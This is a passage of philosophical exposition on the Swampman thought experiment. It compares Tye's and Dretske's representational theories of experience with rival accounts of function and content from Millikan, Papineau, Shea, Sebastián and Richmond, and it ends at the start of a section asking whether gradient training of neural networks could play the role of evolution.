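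Tye uses panpsychism to explain why there is consciousness at all, and he keeps the tracking theory to explain why seeing a tomato differs from seeing a lawn. On his view, particles with bare consciousness can form larger states that play a certain role in a brain. He takes this role from global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when its information is widely available to processes such as memory and reasoning, and he includes tracking in it. When such a state tracks redness, redness becomes part of what the experience is like.

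Mendelovici and Bourget object that Tye has not explained how the bare consciousness of particles passes to a whole brain, or why tracking a property should give an experience one particular character. They also doubt that he has solved the problem of vagueness. Tye accepts that it can be vague whether a state tracks something, so it can be vague whether a creature has an experience with a particular character. He thinks only bare consciousness has no borderline cases, and that we confuse it with ordinary consciousness.

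The book's answer about Swampman depends on what tracking requires. His particles are of the same kinds as Davidson's, so they have the same bare consciousness. If tracking is only a matter of present causes and effects, his state R tracks red just as Davidson's did, and tomatoes look red to him. If tracking requires selected function, R tracks nothing. Swampman would then consist of conscious particles but, like the dead tree, would not see red or feel pain. Mendelovici and Bourget describe Tye's notion of tracking broadly enough to cover both causal indication and having the function of indicating.

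The argument from vagueness also raises a problem for Dretske. Selected functions develop gradually as a trait spreads because of what it does. If Swampman had descendants, there might be no exact generation in which their eyes first acquired the function of indicating colour. On Dretske's theory, some of them would then be borderline conscious. Tye could allow borderline cases of seeing red, but he thinks there are no borderline cases of being conscious in the most basic sense.

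In 2023 Tye also defended contingentism. According to Closer To Truth, he proposed it as the best defence of physicalism, although he no longer fully accepted physicalism. On this view, a conscious state is identical with some physical state in the actual world, but the two could have been distinct, so zombies are possible. This does not imply that Swampman is a zombie, because he could in principle form in the actual world, where the identity holds. Whether he would feel anything depends on which physical states conscious states are identical with, and in particular on whether being in those states requires a past.

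### Tye and Dretske compared

The table compares Tye's view at each date with the verdict that Dretske reached in 1995.

| Date | Tye on Swampman | Relation to Dretske's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | He has experiences; content depends on optimal conditions | Disagrees |
| 1998 | He has experiences, because his states track things in conditions where he flourishes | Disagrees |
| 2000 | He has experiences, and inverting lenses would not change them | Disagrees about Swampman, but agrees that a human traveller's experience stays the same |
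| Interview, 2009 or later | He has no experiences | Agrees |
| 2019 | Two duplicates with different pasts can differ in experience | Agrees that the past matters, but stresses the individual's own past |
| 2021 | His particles have bare consciousness; whether he sees red depends on what tracking requires | Adds a basic consciousness that needs no function |

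## Can optimal conditions be defined without an evolutionary past?

Before accepting Dretske's verdict on Swampman, Tye tried to avoid it, which required a standard of good working order that a creature without ancestors could meet. Philosophers of biology have proposed several such standards, because they also want to explain what hearts and eyes are for, and some doubt that this depends on the organs' history. Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, concludes that a theory of representation should use a notion of function that doesn't depend on a trait's history.

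Suppose Swampman formed a few seconds ago and is looking at a ripe tomato in daylight. His visual system is in state R. For him to see the tomato as red, some feature of him or his surroundings must already make daylight, rather than the light of a red lamp, optimal for him. A definition of optimal conditions must specify that feature without mentioning what R means.

### The usual conditions

The simplest proposal, which Speaks mentions for Swampman, is that usual conditions are optimal. Around the swamp, daylight is common and red lamps are rare. In daylight, red things and nothing else would cause R, so R represents red and the tomato looks red to him.

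"Usual" has to mean usual in Swampman's surroundings, since a life of a few seconds is too short to contain usual conditions. But it isn't clear how far the surroundings extend. If Swampman forms in a photographer's darkroom, red light is usual in the room but daylight is usual in the county. If the room sets the standard, white paper causes R as regularly as tomatoes do. We can't choose the county on the grounds that people see colours correctly in daylight, because that assumes what we set out to explain.

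What usually happens can also be a failure. Ruth Millikan pointed out that most sperm never reach an egg, though their function is to fertilise eggs. Similarly, if Davidson had cataracts, Swampman has them too. His cloudy lenses discolour everything he sees, so the usual conditions for his vision are not optimal.

Tye's definition also says that R must occur *if* something red is present, but a tomato behind Swampman's back doesn't cause R even in perfect daylight. Robert Cummins discusses this kind of problem in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his 1989 book on mental representation. A cat will reliably cause someone to think "cat" only if the person pays attention and draws the right conclusions from what they know. Knowledge and inference already involve states with content, so a theory of content can't simply list them among the optimal conditions. The problem is milder for colour, because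 we can describe open eyes and a clear line of sight in physical terms.

### Conditions in which a creature flourishes

Tye himself suggests defining optimal conditions by what is good for the creature, whether or not those conditions are usual. Conditions are optimal for Swampman if, under them, his states lead him to behave in ways that suit his surroundings, so that he meets his needs and flourishes. Under a red lamp, a pale unripe tomato might also cause R, and he would pick it by mistake. Daylight is therefore better for him, and since R tracks red in daylight, R represents red.

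This test gives a result immediately, even if Swampman has not yet eaten anything, because it concerns how he *would* fare. It also seems reasonable to say he has needs, since he will starve without food whoever his ancestors were.

However, a state can be useful without being accurate. A rabbit that bolts at every passing shadow may outlive one that waits to make sure there is a hawk. If the rabbit's alarm state represents whatever that state tracks when the rabbit is doing well, it may represent shadows, in which case the rabbit makes no mistake when it bolts from a shadow and there is no hawk. Tye might accept this, as some philosophers accept that the state that makes a frog snap represents small dark moving things and not flies.

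How things look would also depend on how well someone copes. In her thesis, Macpherson describes a person on Earth who is fitted with inverting lenses. At first the sky looks yellow and the person gets colours wrong. With practice the person learns to name and use colours correctly, but says that things still don't look the way they used to. Amnesia then erases every memory from before the adaptation. Macpherson finds it plausible that things still look inverted, because losing a memory doesn't seem to change how a tomato looks.

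The flourishing test gives the opposite result. Tye wrote that in a new setting his experiences would change their contents as they came to track different things and "to give rise to behaviour appropriate to them". Macpherson explains that Tye was supposing that the optimal conditions had changed to include the lenses. On this view, the inversion ends when the wearer has fully adapted. Tomatoes put the wearer into G, the state that green things used to cause, but G now represents red. However, the wearer who had adapted and still had their memories said that things looked different.

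### True beliefs or a good life?

Speaks presents a dilemma for anyone who tries to define optimal conditions for a creature like Swampman. We could define them as the conditions in which his experiences lead him to true beliefs. This excludes the red lamp, which would lead him to believe that a white wall was red. But a belief is true only if things are as it represents them, so we would need to know what his beliefs represent before we could say what his experiences represent. If his belief that the wall is red gets its content from R, the account is circular. If it gets its content some other way, we need a separate theory of belief that works for Swampman, and that theory would not help us define optimal conditions for a baby who sees colours but has no beliefs about them.

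Defining optimal conditions by flourishing avoids the circle, since we can describe food and health without mentioning content. But a creature might flourish equally well with its colour states swapped. Suppose Swampman wore inverting lenses and adapted to them. Tomatoes would cause G and lawns would cause R, but he would pick tomatoes and mow lawns as successfully as before. R would track green with the lenses and red without them, and he would flourish either way, so flourishing doesn't determine which colour R represents.

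A defender of the test could hold Swampman's present habits fixed. He now reaches for things that cause R, so if someone fitted the lenses today, he would pick green tomatoes and leave the ripe ones. This favours the conditions without lenses, at least for the colours that matter to him. But Swampman can tell many shades apart, and his health wouldn't suffer if the states for two similar blues changed places. Letting content depend on his diet is also odd. If he were allergic to tomatoes, he might do better in light that hid their colour.

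In his argument about inverted colour vision, Jason Ford identifies a similar gap in evolutionary accounts, so the indeterminacy is not unique to present-tense accounts. But an evolutionary history at least excludes newly fitted lenses from optimal conditions, whereas the flourishing test excludes them only if they make Swampman worse off.

Another way to avoid the dilemma is to define optimal conditions by example, as conditions like those on an occasion when a red tomato caused R in someone. Cummins describes this approach in *Covariance II* and grants that it needs no words for meaning or belief. He compares it to explaining caloric, the fluid once identified with heat, as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. This identifies something without explaining what it is. The tomato example has the same problem. We could have pointed instead to an occasion when a white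 wall under a lamp caused R, but we chose the tomato because we already took R to mean red.

### The duplicate with faulty lenses

Speaks also describes a swamp duplicate whose faulty lenses make two different states track yellow. To fill in the details, let Y be the state that yellow things normally cause in people, and B the state that blue things normally cause. The duplicate forms with a lens already in each eye. Both lenses block blue light, so blue things look black. The left lens lets yellow light through unchanged, but the right lens turns it into blue light. A lemon therefore causes Y when only his left eye is open, and B when only his right eye is open.

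Suppose also that the lenses protect his eyes from a glare that would otherwise blind him, and that he picks the lemon whichever eye he uses. He flourishes with the lenses in, so by the flourishing test his optimal conditions include them. In those conditions, Y and B each occur only because of yellow things. If we allow each state its own optimal conditions, with the relevant eye open, both represent yellow. Representationalism then implies that the lemon looks the same to him through either eye.

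But he will say that it doesn't. His brain is just like that of a human wearing the same lenses, and when that human switches eyes, the lemon seems to turn from yellow to blue. The duplicate will describe the same change. The tracking theorist then has to explain why he notices a change that, according to the theory, never happened, whereas on Inverted Earth the theorist had to explain why a traveller didn't notice a change in her experience.

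This makes the case harder for Tye than the case of the creature that evolved with two states for red. The duplicate does notice a difference, which suggests that Y and B differ in content. Tye could explain the difference if optimal conditions excluded the lenses, because B would then track blue. But nobody inserted these lenses, and by the flourishing test the duplicate is better off with them.

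### What a part contributes now

On the causal-role account that Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain some ability of the whole system. The heart's function is pumping, for example, relative to the body's ability to get oxygen to its muscles. This definition mentions neither the past nor what is good for the creature, and it works for accidental creatures too. Sebastián recalls Christopher Boorse's example of a population of rabbits that comes into existence by chance. Boorse thought we could still assign functions to their parts, although the rabbits had no history of selection.

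Swampman's visual system likewise has a function from the start, because it helps explain how he can pick ripe tomatoes. It makes that contribution in daylight, and if daylight conditions are the optimal ones, R represents red.

The answer changes if we explain a different ability. Swampman can also tell when someone has switched on a red lamp, because the white walls around him then cause R. This ability depends on R responding to the light that reaches his eyes, which it does as well under a lamp as under the sun. R would then represent reddish light rather than a red surface. Swampman has both abilities, and a scientist might be interested in either. But the scientist's interests can't determine how a tomato looks to Swampman, although a physiologist's interests can determine which of the heart's effects we call its function. If we insist on explaining his ability to see surface colours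 *correctly*, we return to the circular definition.

Cummins's definition also has trouble with broken parts, since it gives a part a function only if the part can perform that function. Suppose an injury makes Swampman's visual system produce R at random. The system can no longer help him pick tomatoes, so it no longer has that function. It has no conditions in which it would work well, so we can't say it is misrepresenting anything.

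In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristián Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an **organisational account**, in which the relevant ability is the system's ability to maintain itself rather than one chosen by an observer. A part has a function if it helps maintain the system's organisation and that organisation in turn produces and maintains the part. The heart, for example, sends blood to every organ, including itself. The system must also have different parts that contribute in different ways. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it lacks such parts, so it has no functions on this account.

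Lightning produced Swampman's eyes, so on a strict reading of "produces and maintains" they have no function yet. They might gain one soon, since the light-sensitive ends of the eye's receptor cells renew themselves in roughly ten days. If maintenance alone is enough, his eyes have functions as soon as his blood begins to feed them, and R can represent red almost at once, provided that seeing red helps to keep him alive.

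Defining optimal conditions in terms of flourishing may not help much. Many people who can't tell red from green live long and healthy lives, and it is hard to believe that recognising a particular shade of lilac has ever kept anyone alive. Self-maintenance is more precise than flourishing, but it has the same problem, because Swampman's body would maintain itself equally well if he had adapted to inverting lenses.

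### What a part would do

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking account of functions in 1987. On their **propensity account**, a part has the function of producing an effect if producing it makes the part's owner more likely to survive in its natural habitat. They compare functions to dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Swampman's eyes can improve his chances of survival even if a second bolt of lightning kills him a moment later. His visual system therefore has functions immediately, and R can represent red.

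The difficulty is defining "natural habitat". Gills help a fish in water but not on a riverbank, so we have to know which place counts as its habitat before we can say what gills are for. For a fish, the obvious answer is the place where its ancestors lived. Swampman has no ancestors, and if his natural habitat is wherever he formed, the darkroom counts after all.

Bence Nanay's **modal account** (2010) compares possible situations instead. A trait has the function of doing F if, in some situation fairly close to the actual one, it does F and this adds to the organism's fitness, which includes its reproductive success. That situation must also be closer to the actual one than any in which the trait does F without adding to fitness. A heart that has just stopped still has the function of pumping, because little would have to be different for it to pump and keep its owner alive. Nanay can therefore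 allow for breakdown better than Cummins can.

On the modal account, Swampman can see red on his first day, because in the next minute the tomato's colour could easily put him into R and lead him to eat the tomato, which would do him good. But suppose an eccentric at the edge of the swamp is about to give him a meal every time a white wall under a red lamp puts him into R. Responding to such walls would then be good for him in a situation very close to the actual one, so the account would count it as a function of his visual system, even though what R represents shouldn't depend on a stranger's plans.

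Inverting lenses are also a problem for Nanay's account. For the duplicate who forms on Inverted Earth with lenses in place, responding to green is already useful. Since no situation is closer to the actual one than itself, responding to green is a function of his visual system. The same holds for a human traveller who wears the lenses. The account does treat duplicates alike, but it does so by letting a move to a new planet change what the traveller's states are for.

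Jesse Prinz also appealed to nearby situations, but he considered what causes a concept to occur in them and left fitness out. On his definition, quoted in Artiga (2012), dogs covary with a concept in the relevant way if, other things being equal, they cause the concept to occur in all nearby possible worlds where the person has that concept. Prinz meant this to solve the Swampman problem. No dog has ever caused Swampman to think of dogs, but in nearby worlds dogs do. By the same reasoning, R could represent red before Swampman had seen anything red.

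Since Prinz doesn't mention benefits, it doesn't matter that Swampman might do equally well with his colours swapped. But worlds with red lamps are nearby too, and in those worlds white walls cause R. The phrase "other things being equal" has to exclude the lamps, so it needs explaining as much as "optimal" did. Prinz's full theory also requires that the thing a concept represents, such as a dog, played a part in first forming the concept. This helps with error, but it reintroduces a short history that Swampman lacks.

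### Doing without optimal conditions

Jerry Fodor once favoured ideal conditions himself. He later tried to explain error without them, by looking at how a state's causes depend on one another. Cummins sets out the proposal in *Covariance II* with the example of a person who sometimes mistakes a shrew for a mouse. Both animals cause the person's mental symbol for mice, but Fodor thinks that the symbol means *mouse* because of two facts:

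1. If mice didn't cause the symbol, shrews wouldn't cause it either.
2. If shrews didn't cause the symbol, mice still would.

Shrews cause the symbol only because they look like mice, and the person could learn to tell the two apart. Fodor calls this **asymmetric dependence**. On this theory, lamp-lit white walls cause Swampman's state R only because red things do, whereas red things would cause R even if the walls did not. R therefore represents red, and it is in error when a white wall causes it. Fodor's 1990 version also requires that something of the right kind has actually caused the state at some time, and the tomato in front of Swampman meets that condition.

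The theory avoids Speaks's dilemma because it doesn't appeal to true beliefs or to flourishing. Its weakness is the claim that the dependence runs in only one direction. Mice and shrews both cause the symbol by looking mousy. If the person learns the difference, shrews no longer look mousy to them, but mice still do and still cause the symbol. Now suppose a disease disfigures all the mice, so that they no longer look mousy. Shrews still do and still cause the symbol, so the first of Fodor's facts appears to be false. To make it true, we have to break the connection between the mousy look and the symbol. But if we had broken that connection in the shrew case, mice would have stopped causing the symbol too.

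Fodor therefore gets the asymmetry only by breaking the chain at one place for mice and at another for shrews. Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to someone who is happy to do this, but he doubts that such carefully arranged conditionals could explain why the symbol means *mouse*.

The same problem arises for colour. Red surfaces and lamp-lit white walls both cause R by sending similar light to the eye. If someone repainted every red thing green, the walls would still cause R. The light itself is an even better candidate for what R represents. If that kind of light didn't cause R, tomatoes wouldn't either, but if tomatoes turned green, the light would still cause R whenever it reached the eye. Fodor might answer that many mixtures of light can cause R, so no single kind of light is its basic cause. But many reflectances can make a surface red, so he would need to explain why red surfaces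 are more unified than the light they reflect.

Cummins adds a story about a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. Broomhilda's mental symbol responds to shrews only because the tribe wants mice, but it would respond to mice only because she has practised on shrews. Each connection depends on the other, yet Cummins thinks the symbol means *mouse*. Fodor replies that only present dispositions matter, however the person acquired them. Cummins finds this reply ad hoc, but it allows the theory to apply to Swampman, who never learned anything.

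### A short past

The remaining accounts require a past, but one that Swampman could acquire within his lifetime, so they give up the claim that his states have content in his first few seconds. Dretske proposed an early version in 1981. Sebastián explains that Dretske distinguished a learning period, during which a state must indicate its object perfectly, from later life, when the state can occur without that object and so be in error. Fodor objected that the learning period doesn't rule out enough. Even if only red things caused a state R during the learner's lessons, a white wall under a red lamp would also have caused R if the teacher had happened to show it. The lessons therefore don't show that R was ever tied to red alone.

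Justin Garson broadens the idea of selection so that it can take place inside one brain. On his account, a function of a trait is an activity that helped the trait get reproduced *or retained* better than others in the same population. Connections between brain cells compete, and the brain keeps some and loses others. If it keeps a connection because of what the connection does, that activity is the connection's function. Garson also requires that members of the population affect one another's chances. This excludes rocks on a beach, where hard ones outlast soft ones but their hardness has no function.

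Swampman has no functions of this kind when he first sees the tomato. He could acquire some by learning a new skill, such as sorting tomatoes by ripeness. But lightning gave him an adult's visual system, with most of its connections already settled. If those connections stay in place without competing with any others, they may never acquire a function. He could then become expert at sorting tomatoes while the basic colour states he relied on still represented nothing. Sebastián also thinks it implausible that all states with content come from learning.

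Nicholas Shea's theory, set out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), deals better with abilities that Swampman already has. Shea begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances. Such an outcome can be a basis for content if its good effects have helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it. Natural selection can do this, but so can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the individual's own survival. A state represents the condition it correlates with if that correlation explains how the system achieved those outcomes.

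Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report Shea's view that a newly created Swampman's states have no settled content, but can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. R therefore doesn't yet represent red when he first looks at the tomato. After he has found and eaten several tomatoes, the correlation between R and red things helps to explain why he is well fed, and R can represent red.

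This avoids both sides of Speaks's dilemma. Shea can describe Swampman's successes as meals eaten and injuries avoided, without assuming that any of his beliefs are true. Those successes also took place under particular conditions. Swampman might have done equally well with inverting lenses, but he didn't wear any, and R correlated with red when he found his food. Shea's account has more trouble with shades that have never affected Swampman's success. It also has trouble with the duplicate with faulty lenses, because after a month of picking lemons with either eye, both of his states would have led to success by correlating with yellow.

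Shea's theory is about the representations that cognitive science uses to explain behaviour, not about what experience is like. A representationalist who combined it with the claim that content fixes phenomenal character would have to say that the tomato doesn't look any way to Swampman at first. It would come to look red to him at some point during his first few meals, perhaps after a period when it was indeterminate whether he saw anything, even though he would describe the tomato in the same words throughout.

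## Is Swampman a fair test of a theory of content?

Many philosophers think a theory that implies Swampman has no mind must be false, so they look for a standard of good working order that he could meet. This search makes sense only if an imaginary creature can count against a theory of content. Several defenders of teleosemantics argue that Swampman cannot. Some say there is no scientific reason to group him with us, and others say a theory of what representation actually is need not cover creatures that don't exist.

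### Alike for a reason

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, first asks whether the dispute is only about words. She recalls William James's story of a camping party that argued about whether someone had gone round a squirrel. As the person circled a tree, the squirrel kept to the far side of the trunk, always facing them. "Going round" can mean passing to the north, east, south and west of something, or passing in front of, beside and behind it. The two usually happen together, so ordinary usage doesn't settle the case. In real people, human brains and human histories also go together, but Swampman has only the brain. Perhaps we can choose whether to call what he does "thinking".

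Millikan believes more is at stake, because the sciences need categories that support predictions. A student can dissect one frog and learn about frogs in general. We can generalise from one sample of gold because all samples have the same inner structure. Frogs differ in their genes, but they are alike because their genes are copied from common ancestors and natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Millikan calls a group a **real kind** if we can reliably generalise from some of its members to others, and there is a good reason why we can. Whatever explains the likeness between members defines the kind, so gold is defined by its inner structure and frogs by their shared history.

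Swampman and Davidson belong to a real kind, because their identical inner structure explains why they are alike. By examining Swampman, you could learn that Davidson is tall, plays the piano and speaks French with an accent. You and Davidson also belong to a real kind, *Homo sapiens*, because of your shared ancestry. It doesn't follow that you and Swampman belong to a real kind. Humans generally salivate at food, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman, who is just like Davidson, probably does too. But this inference works only because the story makes Swampman match Davidson. Nothing in nature connects Swampman to humans in general. Millikan concludes that psychology does not cover Swampman and that he has no beliefs.

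One could reply that Swampman and humans form a kind because their brains are organised similarly. Millikan answers that we could change a swamp person molecule by molecule into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower without finding a natural boundary. This is not a strong answer on its own, because a gradual series can connect very different things, and she accepts that even chairs form a rough real kind.

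Neander's *Swampman Meets Swampcow*, published in the same journal issue, adds an accidental duplicate of a cow. The swamp cow would moo and give milk, but biologists classify animals by descent, so it would not be a cow. Millikan reports that Neander thinks philosophers should not meddle with the biologists' definition of a species, which also excludes Swampman from our species. The example shows that we can readily give up a strong first impression in favour of a scientific classification. However, the swamp cow would still weigh as much as the original, because weight doesn't depend on ancestry. The example therefore tells us about Swampman's mind only if having a thought is more like being a cow than like having a certain weight.

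### Water and belief

David Papineau used to say that a sufficiently good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau (2001) explains why he became dissatisfied with this. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau thought it would clearly be wrong. He considered answering that Swamppeople might be conscious even if they had no beliefs, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and still eat them. Killing a person seems worse because people make plans and form relationships, which requires states with content.

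Papineau now distinguishes the everyday role of a mental state from whatever fills that role. The role of water is to be a colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H₂O fills it. Beliefs have an everyday role in explaining what people do, and Papineau thinks that states with selected functions fill it. If you were dying of thirst in an imaginary desert, you would be glad to find some other liquid that filled the role of water, but this wouldn't show that chemists are wrong about what water is. Similarly, we would care about imaginary Swamppeople because their states filled the role of belief, but this does not refute a theory about what fills that role in the actual world.

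Papineau accepts that the theory would be false if there were plenty of actual Swamppeople. If there were only a few, a theorist could set them aside for simplicity, as a chemist might set aside rare molecules of heavy water.

The comparison with water also requires a reason to think that selected functions are part of what beliefs are. Chemists identify water with H₂O because its molecular structure explains how it behaves. Papineau admits that a selected function does not explain a state's present effects in this way. He compares learning a state's selected function to learning that your spinning wheel was built as a bicycle. This helps you understand the machine's quirks, though its history does not make the wheel turn now. That is a good reason to study the history of our minds, but it does not show that a state must have that history to be a belief.

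### What the replies need to cover experience

Dretske's theory denies Swampman experiences as well as beliefs, and Tye came to agree. To protect that conclusion, each reply needs a further step.

Millikan's reply works only if shared history, rather than shared inner structure, makes experiences alike. If two people burn their hands, similar events in their nerves seem to explain why they feel similar pains, and their ancestry explains why they have similar nerves. If those events make the pains alike, then pain is more like gold, which is classified by structure, than like frogs, which are classified by history. By Millikan's own standard, Swampman's pain would then be of the same kind as Davidson's. Neander's reply works only if feeling pain depends on biological classification, as being a cow does.

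Papineau's reply would require that something could fill the role of pain without being pain. Saul Kripke argued that although a liquid can look and taste like water without being water, it is hard to see how anything could feel like pain without being pain. Papineau does not claim to solve this problem, and in a footnote he sets aside strongly representational theories of consciousness, such as those Dretske and Tye defend.

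Papineau also has an option that they lack. He allows that when we talk about an imaginary situation, "belief" may refer to whatever fills the role of belief there. Swampman would then have beliefs, even though actual beliefs are states with selected functions. If Dretske said the same about experience, he would grant that Swampman feels pain.

Sebastián reports that Millikan denied that consciousness and content are closely connected, as did Papineau in earlier work. On that view, Swampman could be in pain even if his states represented nothing, which a representationalist cannot accept.

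### The first animal to feel

Peters answers Papineau by arguing that many actual creatures have been like Swampman. Animals did not always have states with content, so for every type of content there must have been a first animal, a mutant, with a useful new state that worked in the relevant way. Natural selection had not yet favoured that state, so on a historical theory it had content only in the mutant's offspring. On a historical theory of experience, the mutant therefore felt nothing, while its offspring could be conscious. Since the state caused the same behaviour in both, being conscious would have made no difference to what they did.

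Peters thinks this conclusion must be false. You pull your hand away from a hot plate because it hurts. And if consciousness had no effect on behaviour, it could not have helped animals survive, which would make it hard to explain why it evolved.

One might object that content emerged gradually. Peters replies that there must still have been a first state with content, however little it differed from the states before it. This is doubtful, since a gradual change need not have an exact starting point. But Peters doesn't need one, because he can compare an early animal whose state clearly had no history of selection with a later one whose state clearly did.

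A better objection is that most new states arise in sensory systems that natural selection has already shaped. On Tye's evolutionary standard, only the system has to work as designed, so a mutant could represent a new shade immediately. To avoid this objection, Peters would have to argue from the beginnings of sensation, when no such system existed.

The argument also needs the same inner process to produce the behaviour in both parent and offspring. A petrol car and an electric car can make the same journey, but this doesn't show that their engines make no difference. In the example, the inner process is the same in both animals, and the only relevant difference between them is in their past.

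A historical theorist could point out that all selected functions have this feature. The first heart had no selected function, but it pumped blood just as later hearts did. Peters agrees that his reasoning extends to other functions. The result is harmless for hearts, because we never thought that having a *function* moved the blood. It is much harder to accept for pain, because we do think that hurting makes us pull our hands away.

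The argument also challenges Tye's attempt to define optimal conditions by flourishing. Peters imagines that the mutant flees from a harmless, slithering animal. Fleeing wastes energy, so the state that causes it doesn't help the mutant to flourish and therefore has no content on Tye's 1998 account. Then the slithering animals catch a disease that would kill the mutant. Fleeing is now useful, so the state gains content, and the mutant may become conscious, although nothing has changed in its brain or behaviour. A theory that ties content to whether a response happens to be useful can therefore make consciousness seem idle, even if it doesn't refer to ancestors.

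### A man made from random DNA

Some critics doubt that Swampman could exist even in principle. Millikan reports that biologists laugh at the story because large molecules such as haemoglobin won't stick together if you throw their parts at one another. She adds that physicists might suggest running the decay of Davidson's body backwards. But then Swampman would run backwards too. His cells would grow younger, and his "memories" would be of what he was about to do.

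Sebastián therefore describes a creature, Randoman, that ordinary biological processes could produce. A computer generates a random string of 0s and 1s and converts each pair of digits into one of the four chemical letters of DNA. A machine builds DNA with that sequence, and scientists put it into a cell that contains the proteins it needs to grow into an organism. Almost every attempt would fail, but by luck one might produce something just like a human baby.

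Randoman is not a clone. If scientists used a map of Davidson's DNA instead, the resulting baby could inherit selected functions, because his genes would be copies of Davidson's. Sebastián compares a machine that reproduces Picasso's *Guernica* by following a list of its brushstrokes with one that makes strokes at random. Even if the random machine happened to produce an identical picture, it would not have copied Picasso's. Randoman grows from an evolved cell, but Sebastián argues that natural selection did not favour such cells for representing anything.

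Unlike Swampman, Randoman has a childhood. He learns to talk, goes to school and perhaps gets a PhD. Sebastián thinks this makes it harder to deny that Randoman feels anything. If he felt nothing, one of the main moral objections to operating on him without anaesthetic would disappear. Yet few people would support creating such beings for experiments. A historical theorist could allow that Randoman acquires some functions by learning, but would then have to explain why experience can depend on learning when other basic representations depend on evolution.

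Randoman does not fully answer Papineau, who says chemists need claim only that H₂O fills the role of water in the actual world, not that it is physically impossible for another liquid to fill it. Randoman is physically possible but not actual, and a random sequence is so unlikely to produce a human being that we can be confident he never will be. Sebastián thinks a theory should also cover beings that might exist in our world in future. Papineau could reply that a theory needs to cover such beings only if they come to exist.

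Sebastián has a stronger argument about explanation, which also applies to Swampman. Suppose Randoman sees what he takes to be strawberries in a shop and goes in to buy them. They turn out to be raspberries, so he buys peaches instead. If we can fully explain his behaviour without mentioning content, we can explain ours without it too. If we need content to explain it, then content does not require an evolutionary past.

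A historical theorist might say that Randoman has only a substitute for content, just as the pool in the imaginary desert contains only a substitute for water. Sebastián replies that we must have the substitute as well, because our states share every feature of Randoman's that doesn't depend on evolution. The comparison with water fails because our rivers do not contain the imaginary liquid alongside H₂O. If the substitute is enough to explain how Randoman shops for fruit, genuine content seems to add nothing to the explanation of how we shop for it.

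The theorist could still point out that history explains why our states work so well, whereas Randoman was merely lucky. That is a real difference between him and us, but history explains how we came to have an ability, not what happens when we use it.

### Taking away the past

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, grants Millikan's main point that we can't discover what representation is by examining Swampman's states unless we already have good reason to count them as representations. But Richmond thinks Swampman is still useful for finding out what cognitive science relies on when it explains behaviour.

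The model for using Swampman as a test is an ablation study, in which researchers remove or disable part of an animal's brain, or study people who have lost that part through injury, to see which abilities depend on it. In Richmond's example, people with damage to an area towards the back and side of the brain, in both hemispheres, may have trouble recognising objects but none in reaching for them, which suggests that reaching does not depend on that area. Nobody dismisses this evidence on the grounds that a damaged brain is abnormal. Likewise, researchers use cardboard shapes to learn how toads detect prey, without having to classify cardboard as prey.

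Swampman is like Davidson without a past. Richmond imagines sending the two men to different laboratories without telling the scientists which man they have. Both teams test memory, scan brains and build models that treat inner states as representations. Their models would be equally good at predicting behaviour, showing how the brain produces it and guiding medical treatment. Richmond concludes that explanations in terms of representation do not rely on selection history. So if we define a scientific kind by its role in explanations, as teleosemanticists recommend, we should not define representation by selection history. This conclusion is about the explanations and does not assume that Swampman's states are representations.

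Richmond admits that ablation studies can mislead. Another part of the brain may take over the missing part's work, or the experiment may add something by accident. In one study of binocular depth perception, participants could still judge depth without binocular cues, but only because the display gave them monocular ones. Richmond therefore has to rule out anything that might make up for Swampman's missing history, and finds no plausible candidate. If anyone worries that Swampman has begun to learn, Richmond suggests testing him sooner.

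The conclusion also applies only to explanations of present abilities, such as memory and navigation, not to explanations of how those abilities evolved. Richmond allows that cognitive science may have some other goal that the team studying Swampman would fail to reach.

The scientists' belief that they are studying an ordinary human might substitute for the missing history. When Swampman calls a white wall under a red lamp "red", they record a mistake because they know how human vision is supposed to work. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) raises the same worry with a man who has a heart attack just as an accidental duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest. On the historical view, something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, and we think otherwise only because the duplicate looks so human. If the scientists learned where Swampman came from, they could still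 predict what he would say about the wall, but they would need a new reason to call it a mistake.

Richmond cites Louise Antony's point that a cancer doctor would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp. The doctor can see that the patient will die without treatment, so present needs provide a standard of health. They less clearly provide a standard for seeing colours correctly, since Swampman might live equally well with some of his colour states swapped. The laboratory case is therefore strong evidence that we can predict and explain behaviour without appealing to ancestry, but weaker evidence that error is possible without a history.

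Papineau's reply still protects a modest theory about what fills the role of belief in actual animals, but it helps Dretske and Tye less. The two laboratories would not directly measure what Swampman feels, so a historical theorist of experience could accept all their results. But if the content that explains behaviour does not need a past, Dretske and Tye would have to say that experience depends on a further kind of content, which does need a past but explains nothing we do. Peters's objection would apply to that content, because the pain would play no part in making you pull your hand off the hot plate.

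Neither Dretske nor Tye can easily dismiss Swampman for being imaginary, since both used imaginary cases in their own arguments. Dretske argued from Twin-Tercel, and Tye drew his conclusion about history from a homunculus head and a body made of tiny spacecraft. If such cases can support a theory of experience, Swampman can count against one.

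## Can gradient training do the work of evolution?

Dretske's theory and Tye's account of optimal conditions for evolved creatures both require a past in which success shaped the senses. Artificial neural networks have no ancestors, but many have a past that looks similar, because gradient training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce their errors. If this can give a network's states functions, or at least settle which conditions are optimal for them, a historical account of content doesn't have to be about evolution. Some of the network's states could then be right or wrong about the world, but that would not make the network conscious, because Tye also requires an experience to be poised to affect beliefs and desires.

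### One training step

A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and converts the total into an output. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) explains that the weights start as small random values and that a procedure called gradient descent gradually changes them to reduce the network's error.

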